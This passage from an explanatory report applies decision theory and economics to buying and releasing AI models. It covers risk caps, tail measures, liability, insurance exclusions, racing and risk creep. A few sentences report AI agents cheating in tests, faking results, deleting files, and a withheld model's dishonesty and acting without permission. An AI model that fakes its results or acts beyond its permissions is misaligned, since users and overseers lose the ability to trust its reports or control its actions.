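A cap on each model's risk also does little to limit the firm's total risk. If the firm runs ten separate agents, each with G's 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster, all ten meet the cap, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 200 a year. AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues found that these frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to decide whether the total is acceptable.

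### The average loss in the worst years

A cap on probability applies equally to a $200 million disaster and a $20 billion one. Banks and investors often use measures that take some account of size. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that a firm will exceed in no more than a chosen share of years. If we count only disasters and set that share at 0.1%, G's VaR is zero because G has a disaster in only 0.05% of years. C has one in 0.2% of years, so its VaR is $200 million.

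But value at risk doesn't measure the size of losses beyond the cutoff. G's figure would still be zero if its disaster cost $20 billion. When a firm combines risks, the total value at risk can also exceed the sum of the separate figures. Three independent agents like G each have a value at risk of zero, but at least one of them has a disaster in about 0.15% of years, which is often enough to raise their combined value at risk to $200 million.

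Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids both problems by averaging the losses across the worst years. In its worst 0.1% of years, G has a disaster half the time and loses $100 million on average, while C always has one and loses $200 million on average. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* shows how to minimize this average directly and notes that a portfolio with a low CVaR must also have a low VaR.

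The result depends on how far into the tail the firm looks.

| Worst share of years | Average loss with G | Average loss with C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $40 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.01% | $200 million | $200 million |

At a cutoff of 0.01%, the two models look equally bad because the worst 0.01% of years are all disaster years for both. A firm that chose this cutoff to be especially careful would see no advantage in G.

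Conditional value at risk also doesn't determine how much the firm should pay to reduce it. Buying G costs $0.3 million a year more on average and cuts the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years by $100 million. The firm still has to decide whether that reduction is worth $3,000 a year for each $1 million.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Expected utility theory explains all caution about money by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, and this leads to strange results. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who would always refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110, however rich they were. If that person maximizes expected utility, they must also refuse a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win $1 billion. Hardly anyone would refuse that second bet, though plenty of people would refuse the first.

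The philosopher Lara Buchak concludes that people can have another reason for caution. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin toss for two cups or none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but cares more about being sure of getting some.

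Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents this second attitude with a function *r* that adjusts the weight of good outcomes. With only two possible outcomes, the value of an option is

worst outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of something better gets a weight of only 25%.

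Suppose the firm values every dollar equally and uses r(p) = p². The figures below are in millions of dollars.

G: −202.2 + 0.9995² × 200 = −2.400

C: −201.6 + 0.998² × 200 = −2.399

Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare disaster, which is just enough to cancel C's advantage and produce another near tie. If the firm used p³ instead, it would buy G. Unlike logarithmic utility, this rule gives the same answer for firms of any size, so it could justify caution even in a company that could easily absorb a $200 million loss.

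Critics reply that Buchak's theory breaks the sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on cases where both give the same result. An example by the economist Maurice Allais can be set up as a lottery with 100 tickets. Option A pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11. The other 89 tickets pay the same under both options. Most people choose B if those 89 tickets pay nothing, but choose A if they pay $1 million, which makes A a guaranteed $1 million. A utility curve alone can't explain both choices, but Buchak's theory can.

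The most widely discussed objection is that such people become inconsistent over time. Suppose they first learn that the winning ticket is one of the first 11. The prizes for the other 89 tickets no longer matter, so the choice is now the same in both versions of the lottery. Someone who planned to take A in one version and B in the other will have to abandon one of the plans.

People who foresee this may even turn down free information to avoid being tempted to abandon their plan. For a firm, that could mean refusing a free safety test, which would be hard to defend. The objection matters more if the firm reconsiders its choice whenever new test results appear than if it signs a single contract in advance.

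### When nobody knows the probabilities

In the example so far, the firm knows that C's chance of disaster is 1 in 500 a year. To establish with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than that, it would need records of about 1,500 years without a disaster, or of one disaster-free year at each of 1,500 similar firms. A new model has no such records. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide this kind of uncertainty.

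The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Cass Sunstein's article *‘We simply do not know’* separates Knight's uncertainty from ignorance, in which people don't even know what kinds of harm to expect. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI is a case of ignorance, because nobody can list all the relevant events. It recommends systematically inventing plausible catastrophes and analyzing them. A firm that did this might find harms it had missed, though it would still have to guess how likely they were.

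Many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first choice suggests they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests the opposite. Both of the bets they prefer have a known chance of winning.

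One rule for acting without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, both models can cause the $200 million disaster, and the total in a disaster year is $202.2 million with G and $201.6 million with C. Under maximin, the choice is therefore C, even though its disaster is four times as likely, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

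A better version for this problem, called gamma-maximin, uses a range of plausible probabilities. It calculates each option's expected result for every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red is worth $33 on average, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67 on average, while a bet on red or yellow could be worth as little as $33. The rule therefore recommends red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, which is what most people choose.

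Some critics find it too pessimistic to judge options by their worst case, and others see no practical reason to dislike unknown probabilities. A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. More permissive rules allow any option that comes out best under at least one plausible probability. These rules are easier to defend than extreme pessimism, but they often don't narrow the buyer's options.

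People can focus on the worst case for two different reasons, as Buchak points out in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. One person may assume unfavorable probabilities because the real ones are unknown, while another gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Better testing would give the first person a reason to be less cautious, but not necessarily the second.

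### The precautionary principle

In environmental policy, worst-case thinking often takes the form of the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would stop an activity until people fully understand its possible harms.

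The Rio version is hard to disagree with. Under it, the firm shouldn't ignore C's risk merely because nobody has measured it, but the principle doesn't specify how much to spend on avoiding that risk. A strong version would rule out C, but also G and quite possibly the old mail system. Critics, including Sunstein, argue that strong versions seem to give guidance only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others. Delay can also harm people, as the study of driverless cars showed.

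The philosopher Jeroen Hopster defends a version of the precautionary principle for cases where cost-benefit analysis doesn't give an answer. He also notes that scholars of the principle seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. Someone still has to decide which threats are realistic, but the theft of a customer database clearly is, so the firm can't use this condition to dismiss the danger.

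### Disasters without an upper limit

The firm assumed that its disaster would cost $200 million, but a larger one may be possible. Suppose that, with each model, a $2 billion disaster is a hundred times rarer than the $200 million one. It would add $0.04 million to C's yearly cost and $0.01 million to G's, and C would still be cheaper. If the larger disaster were only five times rarer, it would add $0.8 million to C's yearly cost and $0.2 million to G's, and G would be cheaper. If disasters also became only five times rarer with each further tenfold increase in size, the expected loss would grow without limit as larger disasters were included.

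A distribution has a "fat tail" if the probability of events falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails follow naturally from limited data. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve of unknown width. Observations help to estimate the width, but the true curve could still be much wider, and averaging over all the possible widths produces a fat tail. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people approach destitution. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that this value can rise faster than the probability of such extreme outcomes falls, however many observations there are. The expected benefit of keeping something in reserve for the worst case is then infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis yields no answer.

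Weitzman avoided the infinity by limiting how bad things can get, using a figure similar to the value of a statistical life. But the answer depends heavily on that limit, and nobody knows how to choose it. In one of his examples, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. He called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and thought it applied much more to climate change than to asteroids, whose orbits and past collisions astronomers know well.

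Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions, such as utility falling without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The frequency of collapses fell fairly quickly as their size increased, so the theorem would require much stronger risk aversion than economists normally observe. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", but that analysts should stay alert to the possibility.

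Nordhaus is persuasive about the infinity, but Weitzman's warning about the choice of limit still holds. Nordhaus suggests a practical way to check how much the tail matters. A city that plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years can redo its analysis for the worst in 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the building rules hardly change, it can stop. If they keep changing, the right rules depend on events the city knows almost nothing about.

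A firm can't lose more than it owns, which limits the problem for the firm. Weitzman agrees that the theorem loses its force where prior knowledge caps the damage. But a developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon has no such cap on the harm to society.

### When C's risk is uncertain by a factor of ten

Suppose the firm's best estimate of C's chance of disaster is still 1 in 500, but the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. C's expected cost is then between $1.64 million and $5.6 million a year. G's remains $2.3 million if its risk is known. C is cheaper only if its chance of disaster is below about 1 in 286.

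A firm that uses only its best estimate of the chance of disaster will buy C, but that is a mistake even for a firm that isn't risk-averse. If the true chance is ten times lower than the estimate, C's expected cost falls by $0.36 million, but if it is ten times higher, the expected cost rises by $3.6 million. If 1 in 5,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 are equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 135 and C's expected cost is $3.08 million. Even if the two extremes have only a 10% probability each, C's expected cost is $2.32 million, slightly more than G's.

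The table uses the three equally likely values wherever a rule needs a single probability.

| Rule | C's chance is 1 in 500 | C's chance is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | C | G |
| Logarithmic utility, $250 million firm | Nearly tied | G |
| Cap of 1 in 1,000 a year | G | G |
| Lowest average loss in worst 0.1% of years | G | G |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | Nearly tied | G |
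| Maximin | C | C |
| Gamma-maximin | C | G |
| Any option that is best under some plausible probability | C | Either |

Under Hurwicz's compromise, the firm chooses C only if it puts more than 83% of the weight on the favorable end of the range. The Rio version of the precautionary principle tends to support G, since G is fairly cheap protection against a serious loss. If the firm buys G and C turns out to be very safe, it overpays by at most $0.66 million a year. If it buys C and the chance is really 1 in 50, it loses $3.3 million a year more than it would with G. The dismal theorem doesn't apply here because the loss is capped.

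But G's risk may be just as uncertain. If it could be as high as 1 in 200, G would cost up to $3.2 million, still less than C's $5.6 million, but might exceed the cap of 1 in 1,000. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers should add a safety margin for such uncertainty under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they often fail to do so. With a tenfold margin, the firm could accept only a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 or lower, so neither G nor C would pass.

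The firm could try to learn more before choosing a model, or it could limit the damage a disaster could do. Suppose it gives the agent access to only a tenth of the customer records at any time, which reduces the worst loss to $20 million. Even with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, C would then cost $2.0 million a year, compared with at least $2.2 million for G. If the restriction costs little and works as intended, the firm can buy the cheaper model without knowing which end of the probability range is right.

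## Who bears the risk

Suppose the $200 million disaster in the worked example also does $300 million of damage to outsiders, such as customers whose stolen records help criminals empty their bank accounts. The total harm is then $500 million, which adds $0.25 million a year to G's expected cost and $1.0 million to C's.

Even if the law makes the firm liable for all the harm, the firm can't pay more than it has. If it goes bankrupt after paying $20 million, it loses no more than $20 million in a disaster, however much others lose. The better choice therefore depends on whether one counts only the firm's losses or everyone's.

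| Losses counted | Model G, $ million a year | Model C, $ million a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own, if it can pay them all | 2.30 | 2.00 | C by 0.30 |
| Everyone's | 2.45 | 2.60 | G by 0.15 |
| Only what the firm can pay | 2.21 | 1.64 | C by 0.57 |

The firm's risk threshold is also far too lax for everyone else. When all harm is counted, C is worth buying only if its yearly chance of disaster is below about 1 in 590, but a firm that can lose only $20 million would buy it even if the chance were 1 in 33.

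### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they do

Someone who can't pay what a court orders them to pay is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and do dangerous things they would avoid if they had to pay for the consequences. In his example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

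The problem is worse under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, than under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless. In the worked example, a firm under strict liability would buy G only if it stood to lose more than $400 million in a disaster. Under negligence, a court that used the Hand formula would find a firm careless for buying C, because G costs $1.2 million more and prevents $1.35 million of expected harm to everyone. A firm that bought G would then owe outsiders nothing, so it would choose G if it stood to lose more than $350 million. But a firm with $20 million would buy C under either rule.

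Liability can work well when the losses are small enough for the responsible party to pay. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares how countries handled cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

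The countries may have differed in other ways, but the comparison fits Anderson's rule that systems fail when one party guards them and another bears the loss. It is most relevant to the ordinary incidents in the worked example, because even a small firm can pay $100,000 for a misdirected file.

### Insurance, minimum assets and safety rules

Insurance could pay the victims of a disaster that the firm can't afford, but the firm has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, full cover for the $500 million disaster would cost $1.0 million a year with C. Without insurance, the firm expects to lose only $0.04 million a year to disasters, so 96% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

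A government can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. The effect depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. If the insurer can tell, it charges $0.25 million for G and $1.0 million for C. The firm then buys G, because it pays $2.45 million in total with G and $2.60 million with C. These totals are the same as when everyone's losses count.

If the insurer can't tell the models apart, it has to charge the same for both. The firm then saves $0.6 million a year by buying C, slightly more than it would without insurance, because it no longer risks its own $20 million. Compulsory insurance would still compensate the victims, but it would make a disaster more likely if it led a firm to buy C instead of G.

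Another remedy is to require firms to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude people who should be allowed to take part. A firm would need $500 million to cover the whole disaster, but the expected harm from a disaster with G is only $0.25 million a year, which many firms with far less than $500 million could afford.

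Courts and legislators can also extend a firm's liability to somebody with more money, such as its parent company or the model's developer. As Shavell notes, this reduces risk only to the extent that the other party can control what the firm does. A developer that runs its own service can add filters and cut off customers who misuse the model. It can't do either for a copy of an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computers.

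A regulator could instead require particular safeguards, such as a limit on how many customer records an agent can open. This works even if the firm has no money, but the regulator has to know which safeguards to require. A firm that follows the rules also doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may use an agent where the old mail system would be better for everyone. Since each remedy has a serious flaw, Shavell suggests a combination would work best.

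### How insurers treat AI losses

American insurers are moving toward excluding AI from ordinary business policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for the US market, published forms that exclude coverage for harm from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a search of regulatory filings found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

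The broadest form of the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job might have a later claim excluded. When insurers began to exclude computer attacks from general policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes found no equivalent for generative AI on the regular state-licensed market.

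The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance and so benefits when businesses worry about gaps in their cover. It also measures filings, not affected customers. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but said nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal. In November, Lucas reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes.

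Many other policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which this silence could lead to disputes over claims. The silence is probably the greater worry for the firm in the worked example, because it would be more likely to claim for a stolen database under a cyber policy than under general liability. Some British insurers are instead stating explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

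A blanket exclusion gives a buyer no reason to prefer a safer model, since it removes cover for both G and C. It may make a large company more careful, because the company has to pay for its own mistakes. If a firm would go bankrupt anyway, the exclusion mainly deprives its victims of a source of compensation. Insurance would do more for safety if insurers charged a lower premium for G, but they would need a reliable way to tell that G was safer.

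### When buyers cannot see safety

Buyers have the same difficulty as insurers. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how this can drive good products out of a market, using the example of used cars, whose sellers know more about them than buyers do. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay $2,000 at most. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left. Once buyers realize this, the price falls to $1,000.

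With more grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every lower price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

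AI safeguards can face a similar problem. Suppose a buyer responsible for everyone's losses would pay up to $1.35 million a year more for G than for C, because G prevents that much expected harm. If the buyer thinks half of the models advertised as guarded are no safer than C, it will pay only about $0.68 million extra. G costs $1.2 million more, so its developer has to lower the price, remove some safeguards or lose the sale. The buyer would need to be about 89% sure that G was as safe as advertised before paying the full price.

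The comparison with used cars isn't exact, because a developer may not know how safe its own model is either. Published tests also give buyers some information, despite the weaknesses described earlier.

Akerlof lists several ways that markets deal with hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. A guarantee makes the seller pay if the product is bad, so it helps a buyer only if the seller has enough money to pay. Brand names work because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. That should encourage developers to fix faults that customers often notice, such as an agent that deletes files, but it gives them much less reason to prevent a disaster that most customers will never see.

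Independent evaluation can help too, but Anderson warns that it matters who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an early American system for evaluating secure computers, the government tested products it would itself rely on. Later European and international schemes let the seller choose and pay the evaluator. This gave sellers a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions, and Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he worked on. He also says a certificate can harm the people it is supposed to protect, because a court may be less willing to make the seller of a certified product disclose how it works.

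Anderson's cases were disputes, so they may make the system look worse than it usually was. An evaluator that depends on its reputation can also resist the pressure, as Concordia AI did in its critical report for DeepSeek. A buyer can learn more from such a report if the developer had to agree in advance to publish it whatever its findings.

### When safeguards depend on other firms

A firm may have little reason to buy a safeguard it knows works if the failures of others can still harm it. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) study this problem in *Interdependent Security*, beginning with airlines. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags carefully and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline.

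Suppose two firms share a customer database. Without safeguards, each firm's AI agent has a 30% chance a year of letting a criminal steal the records, which would cost each firm $10 million. The theft can happen only once, since a second thief would take the same records. Safeguards cost $2.5 million a year and make a firm's own agent completely safe, but do nothing about the other firm's agent. The table gives each firm's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars.

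| | Firm B buys safeguards | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A buys safeguards** | A: 2.5, B: 2.5 | A: 5.5, B: 3.0 |
| **Firm A does not** | A: 3.0, B: 5.5 | A: 5.1, B: 5.1 |

If B buys safeguards, A should too, because it would pay $2.5 million with them and $3.0 million without. If B doesn't, A shouldn't either, because it would pay $5.5 million with them and $5.1 million without. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its decision alone. But the firms pay more than twice as much when neither has safeguards than when both do.

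A's safeguards are worth $3.0 million a year to A if B is protected but only $2.1 million if it isn't, because the records may be stolen anyway. With *n* unprotected firms sharing the database, the value to A in millions of dollars is

3.0 × 0.7ⁿ

With ten such firms, it is only about $85,000. Kunreuther and Heal find that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero in this way as the number of unprotected parties grows.

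A small incentive can therefore be enough to change what both firms do. If somebody pays A slightly more than $0.4 million to buy safeguards, A will buy them whatever B does, and B will then want them too. Together, the two firms would save $5.2 million a year. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms that differ, and works out when a change by some of them "tips" the rest into following. A large customer might start such a change by refusing to share data with suppliers without safeguards.

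Someone who is refused by one AI model may be able to get the same help from another, so a refusal protects the public much better if other developers' models refuse too. A disaster caused by one company could also reduce trust in all of them and lead to stricter rules for all, so each has an interest in its rivals' safety.

But tipping is harder to achieve among developers. The firms in the table suffer the whole loss themselves, whereas most victims of a misused model have no connection to its developer. A developer may therefore gain too little from safeguards to adopt them, even if all its rivals have. An attacker may also need only one weak model, so persuading nine out of ten developers to adopt safeguards could achieve much less than 90% of the benefit.

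### Racing for customers

Competition can make the problem worse if cautious developers lose customers. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million. Thorough safety testing costs $5 million and delays a release. If only one developer tests thoroughly, customers worth $20 million move to its faster rival. The table gives each developer's income after testing costs, in millions of dollars.

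| | Developer B tests | Developer B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A tests** | A: 45, B: 45 | A: 25, B: 70 |
| **Developer A skips testing** | A: 70, B: 25 | A: 50, B: 50 |

Here each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Unlike in the database example, persuading one of them to test wouldn't lead the other to follow, and would only cost the first one money. If each untested release causes $30 million of expected harm to the public, skipping the tests saves the two developers $10 million in total and imposes $60 million of expected harm on everyone else.

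Requiring both developers to test would solve the problem, and so would making them pay for the harm. Each gains $25 million by skipping the tests, so an expected liability of $30 million would make testing the better choice even if the rival skipped it. If developers could not pay the full damages and expected to pay less than $25 million, they would still skip the tests.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they have better information about how capable each team is.

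Anderson argues that it is often rational for software companies to ship an insecure product and fix it later, because the first product to attract many users can dominate the market. Strict security can also deter the outside programmers whose applications make a product popular.

These models don't account for customers who are drawn to safer AI. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet their models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. Customers have good reason to avoid an agent that fakes its results, so competition may push developers to fix that. Competition gives developers less reason to protect strangers from a customer who uses the model to write malware. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite the commercial risk, but the reported faults, dishonesty and acting without permission, would have harmed its own customers.

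### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline, such as the risk from models already available. The baseline determines whether a rival's carelessness affects the safeguards a developer requires of itself. The first safety frameworks appeared in late 2023, and about two years later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, compared those of its members. Companies revise their frameworks, so the table describes them as of that comparison.

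| Developer | Baseline or condition |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Compares a model with current tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Asks whether a model makes "net new" outcomes possible, given existing tools and other advanced models |
| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |
| Google | May make its own measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
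| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection |
| Anthropic | Uses a fixed 2023 baseline for risk before safeguards, but may reconsider the safeguards if a rival reaches a capability threshold without equivalent ones |

OpenAI and Anthropic both attached the condition that they would remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI also had to acknowledge the change publicly and confirm that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic also promised to push for regulation.

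The argument for such rules is that a developer may achieve very little by being careful alone. Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with an attack, and 90 of them would use an equally capable rival if the model refused. Even a perfect safeguard would stop only the other ten. If the safeguard also drove ordinary customers to the rival, the developer would lose money and influence for a small gain in safety. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a baseline fixed in 2023 doesn't reflect changes in the world unrelated to AI.

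This argument depends on how easily people can switch. The rival's model may be harder to find or use, and some would-be attackers will give up after a refusal. If only 40 of the 100 switched, the safeguard would stop the other 60. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards has an incentive to assume that nearly everyone would switch.

The main objection is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, and every new model is allowed to increase it by up to 10%. If each model adds the full 10%, the chance is about 1 in 390 after ten models and about 1 in 92 after 25. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but the total risk is almost eleven times what it was. A fixed limit of 1 in 500 would have stopped the eighth model.

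One irresponsible developer can also lower the standard for everyone by releasing a dangerous model that becomes part of the baseline. Other companies can limit the damage by promising to remain more protective than that developer, but they could keep the promise by being only slightly better. The evidence that the new baseline is tolerable may be weak. Google's framework allowed for adjusting security levels if similar models were widely available and had not "demonstrably" caused or contributed to severe risks, but a model can be dangerous for some time before anyone demonstrates it.

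Buyers can use the same reasoning. Suppose the firm in the worked example argues that criminals already have half of its customers' information from other companies' leaks, so a theft would do $150 million of additional damage to outsiders instead of $300 million. C is then better than G by $75,000 a year, even counting all the additional harm. The calculation is correct if the assumption is true, but each company that relies on it adds to the leaks that the next company can cite.

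A conditional promise can also encourage caution. If developers know that their rivals will relax their safeguards as soon as they do, they gain less by relaxing first. This only works if developers can check each other's safeguards. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current baseline and share enough information for others to check their safeguards. But if the baseline is already too low, matching it does not make it stricter.

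*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, because the risks fall on everyone. It notes that food and drug makers can't be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and calls for governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the limits for AI. It doesn't count industry initiatives as independent, since leading developers provide nearly all the funding. An outside body could set a limit on total risk that doesn't rise with each release, though it would still have to decide how much of that total each developer may use.

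## Lock-in and the value of being able to switch

A firm that buys the cheaper model C can replace it next year if it turns out badly, but replacing it may cost more than it saves. The firm needs some idea of the cost of switching before it chooses.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a technology in use although a better one is available. Switching costs are the money, time and disruption involved in replacing a technology. A popular model isn't locked in if its users would choose it again today.

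Lock-in also differs from a sunk cost, which is money already spent that can't be recovered. If the firm spent $500,000 connecting C to its mail system, that money is gone whether or not it keeps C, so it is no reason to stay. The cost of connecting G is a reason to stay, because the firm can still avoid it by keeping C. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain later ones, that it can make sense to keep obsolete equipment if running it costs less than the total cost of a replacement. That reason disappears when the equipment wears out.

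A firm is locked in to a worse model when switching to a better one would cost more than it saves. Almost every change costs something, so a switching cost alone doesn't amount to lock-in. If switching saves $2 million, the firm will switch at a cost of $0.5 million but not at a cost of $3 million.

Some economists would say that a firm facing a $3 million bill to switch isn't locked in. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reserves the term for cases where people know of a better alternative and could switch to it at no great cost. The firm doesn't meet that definition, because staying is its best option.

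### Where switching costs come from

Products that have to fit together are hard to replace one at a time. More than half of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, because the engineer George Stephenson had used that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. According to Puffert, most engineers have preferred a broader one. But track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use, so the gauge has lasted longer than all the original equipment. Spain has a different gauge from France, and converting its railways would cost an estimated $5 billion.

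An AI agent has to fit the software around it in much the same way. The firm's staff may write instructions and filters to suit C's behavior and connect C to the customer database with tools that only C's developer supports. G might not follow the same instructions correctly, so the staff would have to test everything again.

The firm's employees also learn which letters C tends to get wrong, and they would have to learn G's weaknesses from scratch. The changeover could therefore cause extra incidents even though G is the safer model.

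Contracts can add a minimum purchase or a fee for leaving early. These costs are easier to control than the others, because they end on a known date and the buyer can negotiate them before signing.

### How an early lead can decide the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a whole market can become locked in to one technology even though every user makes a sensible choice. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time in random order and choose immediately. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

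In Puffert's version of the numbers, users who prefer B would get a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A if nobody had adopted either. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* have adopted B, these users compare

A: 8 + 0.1*a*

B: 10 + 0.1*b*

Users who prefer B choose A once it is more than 20 adoptions ahead. The starting payoffs are reversed for users who prefer A, so they choose B once it is more than 20 ahead.

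Until either technology leads by more than 20 users, everyone picks their favorite, and A's lead rises or falls by one at random, like a running count of heads minus tails. After that, all users choose the leader. Reaching that point takes a little over 400 adoptions on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but a lead of ten raises A's chance to about 75%.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the model, contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as more people use them. Hydroelectric power is an example, because builders use the best dam sites first. With such technologies, users move to whichever one is behind, and the market settles near an even split.

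A government will find it hard to correct lock-in with a subsidy. If A is 100 adoptions ahead, a subsidy of 7 for each new user of B changes nobody's choice. With a subsidy of 13, every new user chooses B, and if the subsidy lasts long enough, B takes over the market.

Neither technology is better for everyone in this model, so it doesn't matter much which one wins. Arthur also considered a case where the winner does matter, in which all users have the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever chooses B. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if it had been adopted as many times. In the same way, a cheap AI model that works well immediately could beat a safer one that needs more development.

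### The light-water reactor

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this design dominates largely because of its head start, even though other designs are considered better.

The US Navy had developed light-water reactors for submarines. During the Cold War, the American government cared more about quickly showing that nuclear technology had peaceful uses than about finding the most efficient design. Engineers adapted the submarine reactor for power stations. As they gained experience with this design, it became the sensible choice for the next station too.

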